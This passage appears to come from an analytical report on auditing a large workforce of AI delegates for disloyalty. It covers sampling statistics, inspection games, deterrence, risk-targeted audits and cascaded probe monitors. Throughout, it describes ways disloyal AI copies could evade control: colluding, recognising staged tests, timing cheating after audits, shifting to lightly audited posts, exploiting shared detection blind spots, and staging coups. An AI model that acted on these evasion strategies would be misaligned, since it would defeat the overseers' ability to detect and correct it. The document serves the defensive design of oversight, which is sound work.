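With 700 participants, yearly audits and a detection rate of 50%, the formula for time gives an average of about 25 hours until the first catch. A large fraction of the agents stopped running about 19 hours after participation began to climb steeply, apparently because something external ended their runs. Sixteen audits a year, which a 1% budget would cover in the example regime, would reduce the average to about an hour and a half.

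### When copies defect together

About 95% of the agents in that attack were copies of one model. Even copies of a loyal original may react the same way to the same event. Idowu and colleagues argue that agents built from one model collude more easily because they tend to arrive at the same strategy even without communicating.

This partly helps a regime that relies on sampling. Suppose the delegates run 10,000 versions and one version is disloyal. All 100,000 of its copies are then disloyal, and 60,000 random audits give a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. If only ten of those copies were disloyal, the regime would need 600 million audits for the same chance.

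To benefit, the auditors have to spread the sample widely. Veterinary researchers face the same problem with herds, since animals in one herd resemble each other and the second one tested adds less information than the first. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a correction called the design effect. Applied to delegates, it is

*design effect = 1 + (audits per version − 1) × ρ,*

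where ρ runs from 0, if copies of a version are no more alike than other delegates, to 1, if they are all loyal or all disloyal together. Dividing the sample by the design effect gives the number of independent audits it is worth.

Suppose ten of the 10,000 versions are disloyal, so a million delegates are disloyal. A random sample of 6,000 from the whole workforce has a 95% chance of catching one. If the auditors instead took 1,000 delegates from each of six versions, perhaps because they had tools for only those six, the design effect would be 1,000. The 6,000 audits would count as six independent ones, and the sample would have a 0.6% chance of including a disloyal version.

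### When inspections fail together

The formulas so far assume that each audit of a disloyal delegate has an independent chance of catching it. This is doubtful for copies. If an inspection tool can't detect a flaw in one copy, it probably can't detect it in the others, because they represent the flaw in the same way.

Let q be the chance that the tool can detect this kind of flaw at all, and s the chance that a single audit flags it if so. The detection rate for one audit is then d = q × s. If all the disloyal delegates share the flaw,

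*chance of catching at least one = q × [1 − (1 − sm/M)^n].*

As n grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so the chance approaches q, and more audits can't raise it above q. The table shows three tools, each with a detection rate of 50%, used on a workforce of a billion delegates, a million of whom are disloyal.

| Audits | Every audit independent (q = 1, s = 0.5) | Some flaws invisible (q = 0.8, s = 0.625) | Half of all flaws invisible (q = 0.5, s = 1) |
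|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 37% | 32% |
| 6,000 | 95% | 78% | 50% |
| 60,000 | Almost 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 80% | 50% |

The three tools look similar with 1,000 audits, but with 6,000, the sample meant to achieve 95% achieves only 50% in the worst case. Inspecting every delegate would not help.

Inspectors therefore need to know q as well as d, and they can't work out q from a single average success rate. Testers would have to audit the same planted flaw many times and see whether the tool finds it in some runs or in none. The AuditBench results fall somewhere between the extremes. The investigator's success depended heavily on the behaviour, but in some runs it still found one that it usually missed.

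Adding a second method raises q only if it catches something the first one misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point about filters against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI system reads. In its simulation, four layers of defence cut successful direct attacks from 40% to 6%. The calculation multiplies the layers' miss rates, which is valid only if they fail independently, and the book warns that defences built on the same family of models may fail together. That risk would be especially high for an investigator agent that runs the same version as the delegates it audits.

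Variety among the delegates could help too. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment in which using different algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents. A plot that spans several models also has to hide several different flaws. If a plot needed five unrelated versions, and the tool had a 50% chance of being able to detect the flaw in each, there would be a 97% chance that it could detect at least one. The regime would have to study more versions, though, and models trained on similar data may be more closely related than they look.

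### What full inspection adds at each price

Inspecting every delegate raises the chance of catching a lone traitor from d multiplied by the fraction sampled to d itself, the detection rate of a single inspection. If d is 50%, moving from sampling one delegate in a thousand to inspecting them all raises that chance from 0.05% to 50%. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that certainty would require testing every individual with a perfect test, and that in practice neither is possible for animals. A regime could test every delegate, because it can copy all their running states at the same moment, but no present tool is close to a perfect test.

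Probes are cheap enough to run on every delegate, although nobody has shown that they detect disloyalty. For deeper inspections, the next table gives the price of inspecting every delegate once a year and what a verification share of 1% would buy instead. The last column assumes that the detection rate is 50% at every depth and that misses are independent.

| Depth of inspection | Share for everyone once a year | What 1% buys in a year | Smallest group caught with 95% probability |
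|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a million tokens | 0.06% | Everyone, 16 times | One delegate |
| Audit of 100 million tokens | 6% | 16% of delegates | About 36 |
| Ten times the delegate's own yearly work | 1,000% | 0.1% of delegates | About 6,000 |

An audit of a million tokens is small enough that the regime has little reason to sample instead of inspecting every delegate. Even re-examining the roughly ten million false alarms from each full round, at 100 million tokens each, would raise the total to only about 0.13%.

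While the regime can cover only part of its workforce, the expected number of catches is proportional to the detection rate divided by the cost of an inspection. An audit of 100 million tokens would therefore need a detection rate a hundred times that of a one-million-token audit to catch as many traitors on the same budget. Suppose the smaller audit has a detection rate of only 5%. Sixteen independent rounds of it would still catch a given traitor 56% of the time. The same budget would pay for the larger audit on only 16% of delegates, so even a perfect one would catch a given traitor only 16% of the time.

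The comparison reverses if the cheap audit can't detect the flaw at all, because repeating it sixteen times won't help. That is a reason to give every delegate the cheap audit and also inspect a small sample in depth. If every copy of a version shares the flaw, inspecting a handful in depth might be enough to find it.

### Errors that can be corrected and acts that can't

How long an inspection regime can safely take to catch a disloyal delegate depends on what the delegate can do in the meantime. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Christiano treats the rest of the alignment problem, which is handling catastrophes, separately.

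In Christiano's formal version, the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, must be small compared with everything at stake. Retraining could then limit the growth of the total loss to the square root of the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision would shrink over time. This is mathematically guaranteed for models simpler than neural networks, and Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

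Random audits work well under these conditions. Suppose each disloyal tax assessor diverts 100 units of money a day, and the regime audits everyone yearly with a detection rate of 50%. A lone thief lasts two years on average and takes 73,000 units. Ten thieves last 73 days before the first catch, and together they also take 73,000. So do a thousand, in 17.5 hours. If h is the harm that one disloyal delegate does per year, then

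*average harm before the first catch = m × h × 1 ÷ (rdm) = h ÷ (rd),*

and the size of the group cancels out. The regime can choose r to keep this loss as low as it likes. But the result depends on the first catch exposing the others, perhaps because they share a version or have exchanged messages. If it doesn't, each thief carries on for an average of two years, and a thousand of them take 73 million units.

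Small steps can still add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change must be made in thousands of pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still ruin it if people didn't understand what each piece was for. In that case d would be close to zero for every step, and auditing more often would not help. His definition also requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the retraining process or seize resources. For the regime, this means the delegates must not be able to disable the audits.

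A coup doesn't meet the definition, because one successful coup ends the regime's ability to correct anything. The chance of catching plotters before they act therefore matters much more than the average time it takes to catch them. If ten plotters need one day, yearly audits would catch them in time about 1.4% of the time and monthly audits 15% of the time, even though monthly audits of everyone use 0.8% of the delegates' computation. To do much better, the regime would have to inspect delegates immediately before letting them do anything irreversible. How often it audited everyone else would then hardly matter, and a lone traitor would pass that inspection with probability 1 − d.

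## Whether the risk of an audit deters delegates

Audits could protect the regime even if they never caught a disloyal delegate, because they could deter betrayal. A disloyal delegate may choose not to betray the regime if it expects to lose more from a failed attempt than it would gain from a successful one. The regime might then need fewer audits than it would to find and remove every disloyal delegate. Tax authorities and ticket inspectors rely on this effect, but they deal with people, who want to avoid fines, and AI delegates may not respond to penalties in the same way.

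### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied this question since the 1960s, when they began to analyse arms control and disarmament. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the field that grew out of that work. In an early example, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), Dresher analyses how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

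In the simplest version there is one opportunity to cheat. A violator gains g if nobody catches it and loses L if the inspector does. The inspector audits with probability p, and an audit detects a violation with probability d, so the violator can expect

*(1 − pd) × g − pd × L.*

This is zero or less, and cheating doesn't pay, when

*p ≥ g ÷ (d × (g + L)).*

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general result that reduces to g ÷ (g + L) for audits that never miss. Dividing by d allows for audits that do.

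With a detection rate of 50% and a loss nine times the gain, auditing 20% of delegates is enough to deter them. That is a harsh penalty by human standards. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) mention in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, and a tenfold fine leaves an exporter with a net loss of nine times the turnover. If the loss equals the gain, the regime has to audit every delegate. If the loss is smaller than the gain, no audit rate deters delegates, because even one certain to be audited has a 50% chance of passing.

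| Loss compared with gain | d = 90% | d = 50% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 56% | 100% | No rate deters |
| 9 times | 11% | 20% | 100% |
| 99 times | 1.1% | 2% | 10% |

False alarms weaken deterrence because a loyal delegate may be penalized too, and so has less to gain from loyalty. With a false-alarm rate of f, the threshold becomes g ÷ (dg + (d − f)L). A 1% false-alarm rate hardly changes the 20% threshold in the table, but a 30% rate raises it to 43%.

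### Why heavier penalties may not reduce violations

The threshold applies when the audit rate is fixed, but a regime might instead decide each day whether auditing is worthwhile. If every delegate behaved, audits would find nothing, and the regime would stop them to save computation. Disloyal delegates could then act without being caught, so the regime would have to resume auditing, and those delegates would behave again.

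The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides act at random and neither can do better by changing its odds. The regime audits at exactly the threshold rate, which makes cheating and behaving equally attractive. Delegates cheat just often enough to make auditing and not auditing equally attractive to the regime, which happens when

*share of delegates cheating = cost of an audit ÷ (d × value of catching a cheat).*

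The penalty doesn't appear in this formula. If the regime raises the loss from 9 to 99 times the gain, the audit rate falls from 20% to 2%, but the same number of delegates cheat. The heavier penalty would discourage cheating at first, but the regime would then find fewer cheats and cut back its audits until cheating was as attractive as before.

If the example regime used audits of 2e17 FLOP and valued catching a cheater at the computation one delegate uses in a year, about 1.25 million of its billion delegates would cheat in equilibrium. For that number to fall to ten, the regime would have to value each catch at 4e25 FLOP, which is what the entire workforce uses in a little over an hour. A regime that feared a coup might well value a catch that highly, so the paradox matters more for petty disloyalty than for coups.

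### Announcing an audit rate and keeping to it

The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to an audit rate in advance. As von Stengel recounts, Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector should then announce essentially the same rate as in the mixed equilibrium. Cheating and behaving are equally attractive at that rate, but a very slightly higher one makes behaving strictly better, so nobody cheats while inspections remain. A heavier penalty then reduces the audits needed without causing more cheating. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) likewise expect announced procedures to produce legal behaviour, under reasonable assumptions, even when inspections can give false alarms.

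*Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) explains that a principal who has promised a costly audit may no longer have an interest in carrying it out when the time comes. Outsiders also find it very hard to check whether a principal is sticking to a random schedule. The regime could partly solve this by drawing its schedule from a random seed, publishing the seed's hash at the start of the year and revealing the seed at the end. Delegates could then work out which audits had been due, though they couldn't tell whether the auditors had made any effort.

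The regime also has to promise a rate of audits rather than a fixed number. In the game that von Stengel solves, the inspectee can count the inspections, and under an announced schedule it behaves only until they run out. Suppose the regime audits each delegate in exactly one month of the year, audits never miss cheating, and a delegate loses nine times as much if caught as it gains if it gets away with cheating. The regime's best plan is to give each month from January to November a 1-in-21 chance of the audit, and December a 10-in-21 chance. A delegate can still wait for its audit and then cheat safely in the 52% of years when the audit comes before December. If the regime instead gave every month an independent chance of just over 10%, it would carry out about 1.2 audits per delegate per year, and a delegate would expect to lose by cheating in any month.

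If each delegate is audited once every calendar year on an unpredictable date, as the previous section suggested to avoid long gaps, a delegate that notices its audit in March will know that it is safe until January. To reduce this problem, the regime could add some independent random audits, or audit a copy of the delegate's running state so that the delegate never finds out.

### When random audits beat certain ones

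Economists reached a related result by studying contracts. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm whose income varies and is known only to the firm unless someone pays to verify it. If each income must either always or never trigger verification, the best contract requires it only for low incomes. This resembles an ordinary loan, where the firm either pays a fixed sum or declares bankruptcy and opens its books. Townsend shows that verifying at random can make at least one side better off and neither worse off. Later work on taxes and insurance found that random audits, combined with rewards for audited people found truthful, are optimal in very general circumstances.

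Auditing every delegate is wasteful when the penalty is harsh. If audits are perfect and the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, auditing everyone makes cheating a certain loss, but any expected loss is enough to deter it. Auditing slightly more than one delegate in ten deters just as well. A reward for passing an audit has the same effect as a penalty, because a delegate caught cheating loses the reward. With a reward R, the threshold falls to g ÷ (d × (g + L + R)), where g is the gain from cheating, L is the loss if caught, and d is the chance that an audit detects cheating. With a 50% detection rate and a loss equal to the gain, a reward of eight times the gain would lower the required audit rate from 100% to 20%.

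Townsend's model assumes that both sides agree on the terms beforehand and that verification is always accurate. The regime could perhaps meet the first condition, but no inspection method described so far comes close to meeting the second.

Das and colleagues drop another assumption, that agents will settle on the equilibrium the principal prefers. In their model the principal announces an audit rate for each kind of claim, and the agents then choose the equilibrium that is worst for the principal. In one example, an honest low claim pays 1, a false high claim pays 2, and a liar who is audited has to pay 4. If high claims are audited at rate p, lying is worth 2 − 4p on average. The principal has to audit slightly more than 25% of high claims, because at exactly 25% lying and honesty pay the same, and these agents would lie. When the rates are fixed in advance, heavier penalties and cheaper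 audits can only help the principal, unlike in the paradox above.

Their model still assumes that an audit always exposes a lie, that the penalty at least cancels the gain from lying, and that an audit costs no more than the penalty. It also assumes so many agents that no single one affects the overall pattern of claims.

### Penalties in training

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to language models. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a fuller check. The solver has a built-in reason to misbehave, because ordinary training can favour a persuasive wrong answer over an admission of ignorance. The paper assumes that the solver's gain from misbehaving is smaller than the penalty, and that the auditor gains more from a catch than it loses by auditing.

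The same paradox arises here, because the solver's penalty determines only how often the auditor checks, while the auditor's rewards and costs determine how often the solver misbehaves. Whoever trains the two models can therefore reduce misbehaviour by rewarding the auditor more for catching it. But training doesn't reliably settle at this equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues use a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, this reduced hallucinations on programming problems by as much as 52% compared with the best alternatives they tried.

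This is encouraging evidence about training, but weak evidence about deterrence. Agarwal and colleagues call a reward an incentive for a behaviour if training on it makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model ever thinks about rewards. Penalties change the solver's weights, so they correct it even if it doesn't know about audits or fear them. An audit regime could correct its delegates in the same way, but only for misbehaviour that its audits detect and that happens often enough to train on. Training could not penalise a delegate for a single betrayal that it plans but has never attempted.

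### What a delegate has to lose

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) distinguishes military responses to cheating that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from responses that go further. Restoration alone is a poor deterrent for delegates. If a reset only undoes the delegate's gain, L is zero and the threshold is 1 ÷ d. Only an audit that was certain to happen and certain to detect the violation would then remove the temptation.

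Deletion is a heavier penalty for a delegate that wants to survive, but a delegate may care about some outcome in the world rather than its own survival. Such a delegate still loses something if the regime deletes it, because it can no longer work towards that outcome. If acting now is worth 1 to it and its later opportunities are worth 9, a 20% audit rate would be enough to make it wait. But when its best and last opportunity comes, it has no later ones to lose, so L is close to zero and no audit rate will stop it. The audits would have delayed the attempt until it was most likely to succeed.

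### Copies that decide together

Identical copies may all reach the same decision, so audits may have to deter the group as a whole. If catching one plotter exposes the rest, the group's risk is the chance that audits catch at least one of its m members, 1 − (1 − pd)^m, where p is the audit rate and d is the detection rate. If the group would lose nine times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. At a detection rate of 50%, reaching that 10% requires an audit rate of about 2% for ten copies and 0.02% for a thousand, compared with 20% for a delegate acting alone.

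So copies could be easier to deter than individuals, provided that catching one hurts the whole group. The regime could do this by withdrawing every copy of a version when one is found to be disloyal. If it deleted only the copy it caught, the group might treat that as a small loss, and could even let a few copies misbehave to learn what the audits detect. Blind spots shared by all copies would also limit deterrence. If they cap the chance of detection at 50%, a loss smaller than the gain from misbehaving would not deter the group.

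Das and colleagues found that a principal gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the claims it receives. That result depends on the assumption that no single agent affects the overall pattern, which also fails when copies change their behavior together. A regime that reacted to a sudden shift across all copies of a version might do better than one with fixed rates.

### Delegates that recognise an audit

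A delegate that can tell when it is in a staged test can behave during the test and cheat at other times. Its effective detection rate is then

*d × (1 − share of audits it recognises).*

With a loss nine times the gain and a detection rate of 50%, the regime would have to audit 20% of delegates to deter them. If delegates recognised 26% of audits, as often as Claude suspected a test on the coding problems mentioned earlier, the detection rate would fall to 37% and the required audit rate would rise to 27%. If they recognised 60% of audits, the regime would have to audit half of all delegates. At 80% it would have to audit every delegate, and above that no audit rate would deter them.

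If the regime keeps logs that delegates can't alter, it can audit past conduct, and a delegate that cheats today can't hide it by behaving well when an audit begins tomorrow. Uncertainty about audits can also help the regime, because delegates respond to the audit rate they believe in. A delegate that often mistakes real work for a test may behave well even if it is never audited.

### How much auditing deterrence can justify

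The 20% chance in the first table applies to each violation, so the number of audits per year depends on how long a violation remains detectable. The next table assumes audits of a million tokens, a detection rate of 50% and a loss nine times the gain.

| Time during which an audit could detect the violation | Audits per delegate per year | Verification share |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 0.2 | 0.013% |
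| A month | 2.4 | 0.15% |
| A week | 10 | 0.7% |
| A day | 73 | 4.6% |
| An hour | 1,750 | 111% |

Deterrence justifies auditing a tax assessor about once every five years if diverting money leaves a lasting record. For violations whose traces last only a week, it justifies about ten audits a year, which is still within a 1% budget. That budget would also deter violations detectable for only a day if the loss from being caught were at least 45 times the gain from the violation.

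A coup is different because nobody is left to impose the penalty once it succeeds, and delegates that care about nothing beyond the coup have little to lose by trying. The regime has to rely on removing these delegates, using the more frequent or better-timed inspections described in the previous section. Removing a delegate is also safer when audits seem to have deterred it, because it may only be waiting for a better opportunity.

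## Aiming audits at the riskiest delegates

Random audits are a poor defence against a few plotters in powerful posts, and deterrence may not stop them either. The regime can improve its chances without a larger budget by choosing whom it audits. The next audit does most good if it goes to the delegate with the highest value of

*priority = probability of disloyalty × harm if disloyal × detection rate ÷ cost of the audit.*

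Nobody can measure the first two quantities precisely, but only their ratios between delegates matter. The table assumes that a drone-fleet commander could do 10,000 times as much harm as a tax assessor and is equally likely to be disloyal. In the second row, a probe that catches 43% of disloyal delegates at 1% false alarms has flagged the assessor, which makes disloyalty 43 times as likely as before. (Those rates come from the earlier test on high-stakes conversations, so they only illustrate the calculation.)

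| Audit | Detection rate | Tokens | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax assessor | 50% | 1 million | 1 |
| Tax assessor flagged by a probe | 50% | 1 million | 43 |
| Fleet commander | 50% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Fleet commander, deeper audit | 90% | 100 million | 180 |

Each clean audit roughly halves the chance that the commander is disloyal, so after 14 in a row, auditing an unflagged assessor would take priority. Repeating the short audit also becomes less useful if there are some flaws it can't detect. With the tool from the earlier example, which can't detect a fifth of flaws, the deeper audit becomes the better choice after six clean results, provided it also catches 90% of the flaws that tool can't detect.

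For harm that builds up until the regime catches the delegate, the same reasoning gives a rule for how often to audit. Let p be the probability of disloyalty, h the harm per year, d the detection rate, c the cost of an audit and r the number of audits a year. The expected loss is p × h ÷ (r × d), and for a fixed budget the total loss is lowest when

*r is proportional to √(p × h ÷ (d × c)).*

A commander who could do 10,000 times as much harm should therefore face 100 times as many audits.

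### Critical posts

The regime assigns delegates to their posts, so it can target audits by post without examining any delegate's internals. The most dangerous posts are those that control weapons, data centres, model training and inspection. A delegate that trains new versions could make the next million copies disloyal, and one that inspects other delegates could approve disloyal ones.

If a million of the billion delegates hold such posts, auditing each of them daily, at a million tokens per audit, takes 7.3e25 FLOP a year, or about 0.023% of the delegates' computation. Auditing all the others once a year takes about another 0.06%. Under the square-root rule, this split is right if the holder of a critical post could do about 130,000 times as much harm per year as an ordinary delegate.

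Targeting also greatly reduces the computation needed to catch fast plots. Sampling the whole workforce often enough to catch ten plotters who need a day to prepare took 14% of its computation. If all ten have to hold critical posts, auditing only those posts at the same rate takes 0.014%. Daily audits at random times would catch at least one of the ten within a day about 99% of the time, but would catch a lone traitor only 39% of the time. A deeper weekly audit of 100 million tokens for every critical delegate would take 0.33%.

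These savings depend on the list of critical posts being short and accurate. If 100 million delegates held such posts, daily audits would take 2.3%. A job title may also understate what a delegate can reach. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, which few people would have listed as a critical post. The regime should therefore list delegates by what they can access or alter, including systems they might be able to break into.

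### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Warning signs can raise a delegate's audit priority, whatever its post. Forethought's plan, mentioned earlier, reserves expensive loyalty tests for cases where cheaper ones raise suspicion. A supervisor's doubts about a delegate, or other prior information, could also justify the expensive tests.

A cascade automates this escalation. A cheap check screens everything, and a more expensive one examines only what the first passes on:

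*total cost = c1 + f × c2,*

where c1 is the cost of the cheap check, c2 is what the expensive check would cost if it examined everything, and f is the fraction passed on. Probes on every layer take 0.0008% of a delegate's computation, and a reader as large as the delegate takes 100%. If the probes pass on 1% of the work, the total is about 1%.

The saving can reduce detection, because the second check is never run on cases the first one misses. If the probes forward 43% of disloyal cases and the reader recognises 90% of those, the cascade catches only 39%. Designers therefore set the first alarm threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage.

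### Cascades at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic developed to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier system added 23% to the model's computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The researchers first replaced it with a single classifier that reads each answer with its question, which used 50% more computation than the earlier system.

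They then put a smaller classifier in front, which read everything and passed about 10% to a second classifier roughly three times its size. If running the second classifier on everything would take 1 unit of compute, the formula gives 1/3 + 10% × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing on fewer cases would have saved little, so the next step was a first stage that used less compute.

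The final system uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes on about 5.5%. It costs about a fortieth as much as the single classifier. The single classifier cost one and a half times as much as the system with the 23% overhead, so the implied overhead is

*23% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%,*

or about 1%. This is arithmetic from the published ratios, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also gives roughly 1% for traffic to its Claude Opus 4 model.

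Since the probe uses almost no compute, the second stage must use about a sixth as much per token as the model it protects. With those proportions, one such cascade would use nearly all of a 1% budget. If only 1% of the work reached the second stage, it would use about 0.16%.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. Combining the scores of the probe and the second classifier helped more than combining two text classifiers.

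Google DeepMind built a similar cascade to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). It accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one and sends the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving.

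In one setting, the probe passed about 8% of prompts on to Flash. If all prompts were equally long, that would take about a twelfth of the computation needed to run Flash on everything, so the lower figure presumably reflects shorter prompts or different thresholds. The regime should estimate f by counting computation rather than cases.

Some probes that worked on short prompts failed almost completely on long ones, which ran to as much as a million tokens.

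| Probe design | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, which gives some tokens more weight | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Attention within short windows, using the highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| A design that adds up the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0% | 82% |

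Averaging over a million tokens dilutes the signal from a short suspicious passage. The windowed design in the third row avoids this by scoring ten tokens at a time. The design in the last row missed no long attacks, but it raised an alarm on most harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it raised the training cost 22-fold, according to Kramár and colleagues. An example delegate processes a million tokens in less than six hours, so the regime would have to test its probes on long histories before relying on them.

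A cascade can also run inside a single probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add terms for combinations of activations only while the classification remains uncertain. This performed about as well as computing every term and, on average, used only slightly more parameters than the linear probe. Probes already take so little compute that the regime would gain mainly from a more accurate first stage.

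### Misuse by users and disloyalty by delegates

All three projects look for people who misuse a model. Their cost figures are useful to the regime because cost depends on the size of the models and the fraction passed on. Their error rates don't carry over to disloyalty, because developers can collect thousands of harmful requests to train a detector, but nobody has a comparable collection of disloyal thoughts.

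Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. This argument applies to a user who controls only the prompt, but a disloyal delegate itself produces the activations the probe reads. The fraction passed on could also be much higher in a regime whose delegates discuss weapons and security in their normal work.

OpenAI has used a monitor to find misaligned behaviour by its own coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. This is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, so the review workload can be small, but alert counts don't measure how much the monitor missed.

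### The false-alarm workload

If the regime's first check flags 0.05% of a billion delegates in each round, 500,000 delegates need a second look. Giving each a million-token audit takes 1e23 FLOP, which the workforce uses in ten seconds. Daily rounds would take about 0.011% of a year's computation. With audits of 100 million tokens, daily rounds would take 1.1% and weekly rounds 0.16%.

Almost all of those delegates would be loyal. If 1,000 delegates in the workforce were disloyal and the first check caught 43% of them, only 430 of the 500,000 would be disloyal. A second check with a 1% false-alarm rate would leave about 5,000 loyal delegates under suspicion. Inspecting each of these with ten times the computation of its yearly work would take 0.005% per round, 160 times as much as the second check. Whatever caused the first check's false alarms could also cause false alarms in the second,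 and then many more than 5,000 loyal delegates would remain under suspicion.

Human review would limit audits more than computation would. At half an hour per case, reviewing 500,000 cases would occupy about 125 people for a year, and reviewing that many every day would take about 45,000 people.

These figures are based on one verdict per delegate per round, but the 0.05% rate in Anthropic's trial applied to individual queries. If a probe gave a verdict on every 1,000 tokens and flagged 0.05% of them, it would raise 800 billion alarms a year. A million-token audit for each alarm would take half as much computation as all the delegates' work.

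Because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, Gao argues that operators should count false alarms per task or run they have to review. The regime could combine a delegate's alarms into one case per week. To limit weekly reviews to 0.05% of delegates, the false-alarm rate per verdict would then have to be about one in 60 million, assuming errors were independent.

Gao also warns that a monitor can stay within its false-alarm limit on average but exceed it for particular groups. Delegates in weapons posts might cause most of the alarms simply because of what they work on. The regime would then have to set separate thresholds for them, using examples of loyal delegates in the same posts.

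### Moving to where audits are rare

Targeting audits makes rarely audited posts safer for disloyal delegates. With daily audits of critical posts and yearly audits elsewhere, the regime would catch the first of ten plotters in an average of five hours if they held critical posts, but 73 days if they held ordinary ones. Plotters would do better to prepare in ordinary posts and move to critical ones at the last moment. The regime could respond by auditing every delegate just before it takes up a critical post. If a million critical posts got new delegates each month, these audits would use less than 0.001% of the delegates' computation. The regime would also have to audit ordinary posts at the rates needed for deterrence.

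A delegate with a kind of disloyalty that the scoring tool can't detect gets a low risk score, so it may face fewer audits than it would under random selection. Training the tool on past audits can make this worse. According to Money, the US tax service, the IRS, uses an AI tool trained on earlier audits to give each tax return a risk score before a person reviews the selection. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), from the inspectorate that oversees the IRS, suggests using audit results to improve such models. Those results can correct false alarms, but if the models chose all the audits, the results would provide no evidence about the cases the models had passed over.

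### A floor of random audits

The remedy is to give every delegate some chance of being audited, whatever its risk score. Suppose 1,000 delegates are disloyal, and a risk score places 500 of them among the ten million most suspicious delegates but can't distinguish the other 500 from loyal ones. A 1% budget pays for 160 million audits of 100 million tokens each. If all of them go to the ten million suspects, each suspect gets 16 audits. If each audit has a 50% chance of detecting a disloyal delegate and misses are independent, the audits catch practically all of the 500 disloyal suspects and none of the other 500.

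If the regime instead spends half the budget on randomly chosen delegates outside that group, it misses about two of the first 500 and catches about 20 of the others. Those 20 would be especially valuable because inspectors could use them to improve the score. The benefit depends on whether the audits can detect what the score can't, so the regime should use different tools for auditing and scoring.

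Tax authorities already combine the two approaches. The IRS chooses most audits because something about the return looks wrong, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample to measure how well taxpayers comply. The US Government Accountability Office's report *Tax Gap* (2024) explains that the sample takes account of characteristics such as whether a taxpayer is self-employed.

A random floor doesn't require the same chance for everyone. The regime can audit some groups more often and still estimate how many delegates are disloyal, as long as it records each delegate's chance of selection. If audits raise no false alarms, each disloyal delegate they find stands for

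*1 ÷ (chance of selection × detection rate)*

disloyal delegates. With a selection chance of one in 1,000 and a detection rate of 50%, that is 2,000. A group with no chance of selection never enters the estimate, however many disloyal delegates it contains.

These records matter more when AI chooses the sample. The IRS has tested an AI method for drawing its research sample, and GAO found that the IRS had not fully documented how the models worked. By August 2025 the IRS had recorded how it chose the models and set risk levels, but work on a process for validating them had been on hold since at least May.

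People may also doubt that a sample is random. In July 2022 a news outlet reported that the IRS might not have selected certain taxpayers for research audits randomly. The head of the IRS and members of Congress asked for a review, which TIGTA published as *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). There would be more reason to worry if AI delegates drew the sample, since a disloyal one could leave out its allies. The hashed random seed described earlier would help, as long as whoever draws the seed can't keep redrawing it until the result suits them.

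Random selection can't make up for weak audits. The IRS adjusts for violations that examiners failed to find, which raises its estimate of tax lost to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the adjustment is right, examiners found only about 52% of the underreported tax in the returns they audited. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing why so much went undetected, and in 2025 the IRS was still developing a new way to estimate the undetected amount.

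In the example regime, every ordinary delegate already gets at least a million-token audit each year. To look for flaws that such an audit can't detect, the regime could add 100,000 random inspections a year, each using ten times the computation of the delegate's own yearly work. Together, these would use 0.1% of the workforce's computation. If about 60,000 delegates were disloyal and an inspection of a disloyal delegate had a 50% chance of detecting it, the inspections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

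## Inspectors in layers: the cost of hierarchical verification

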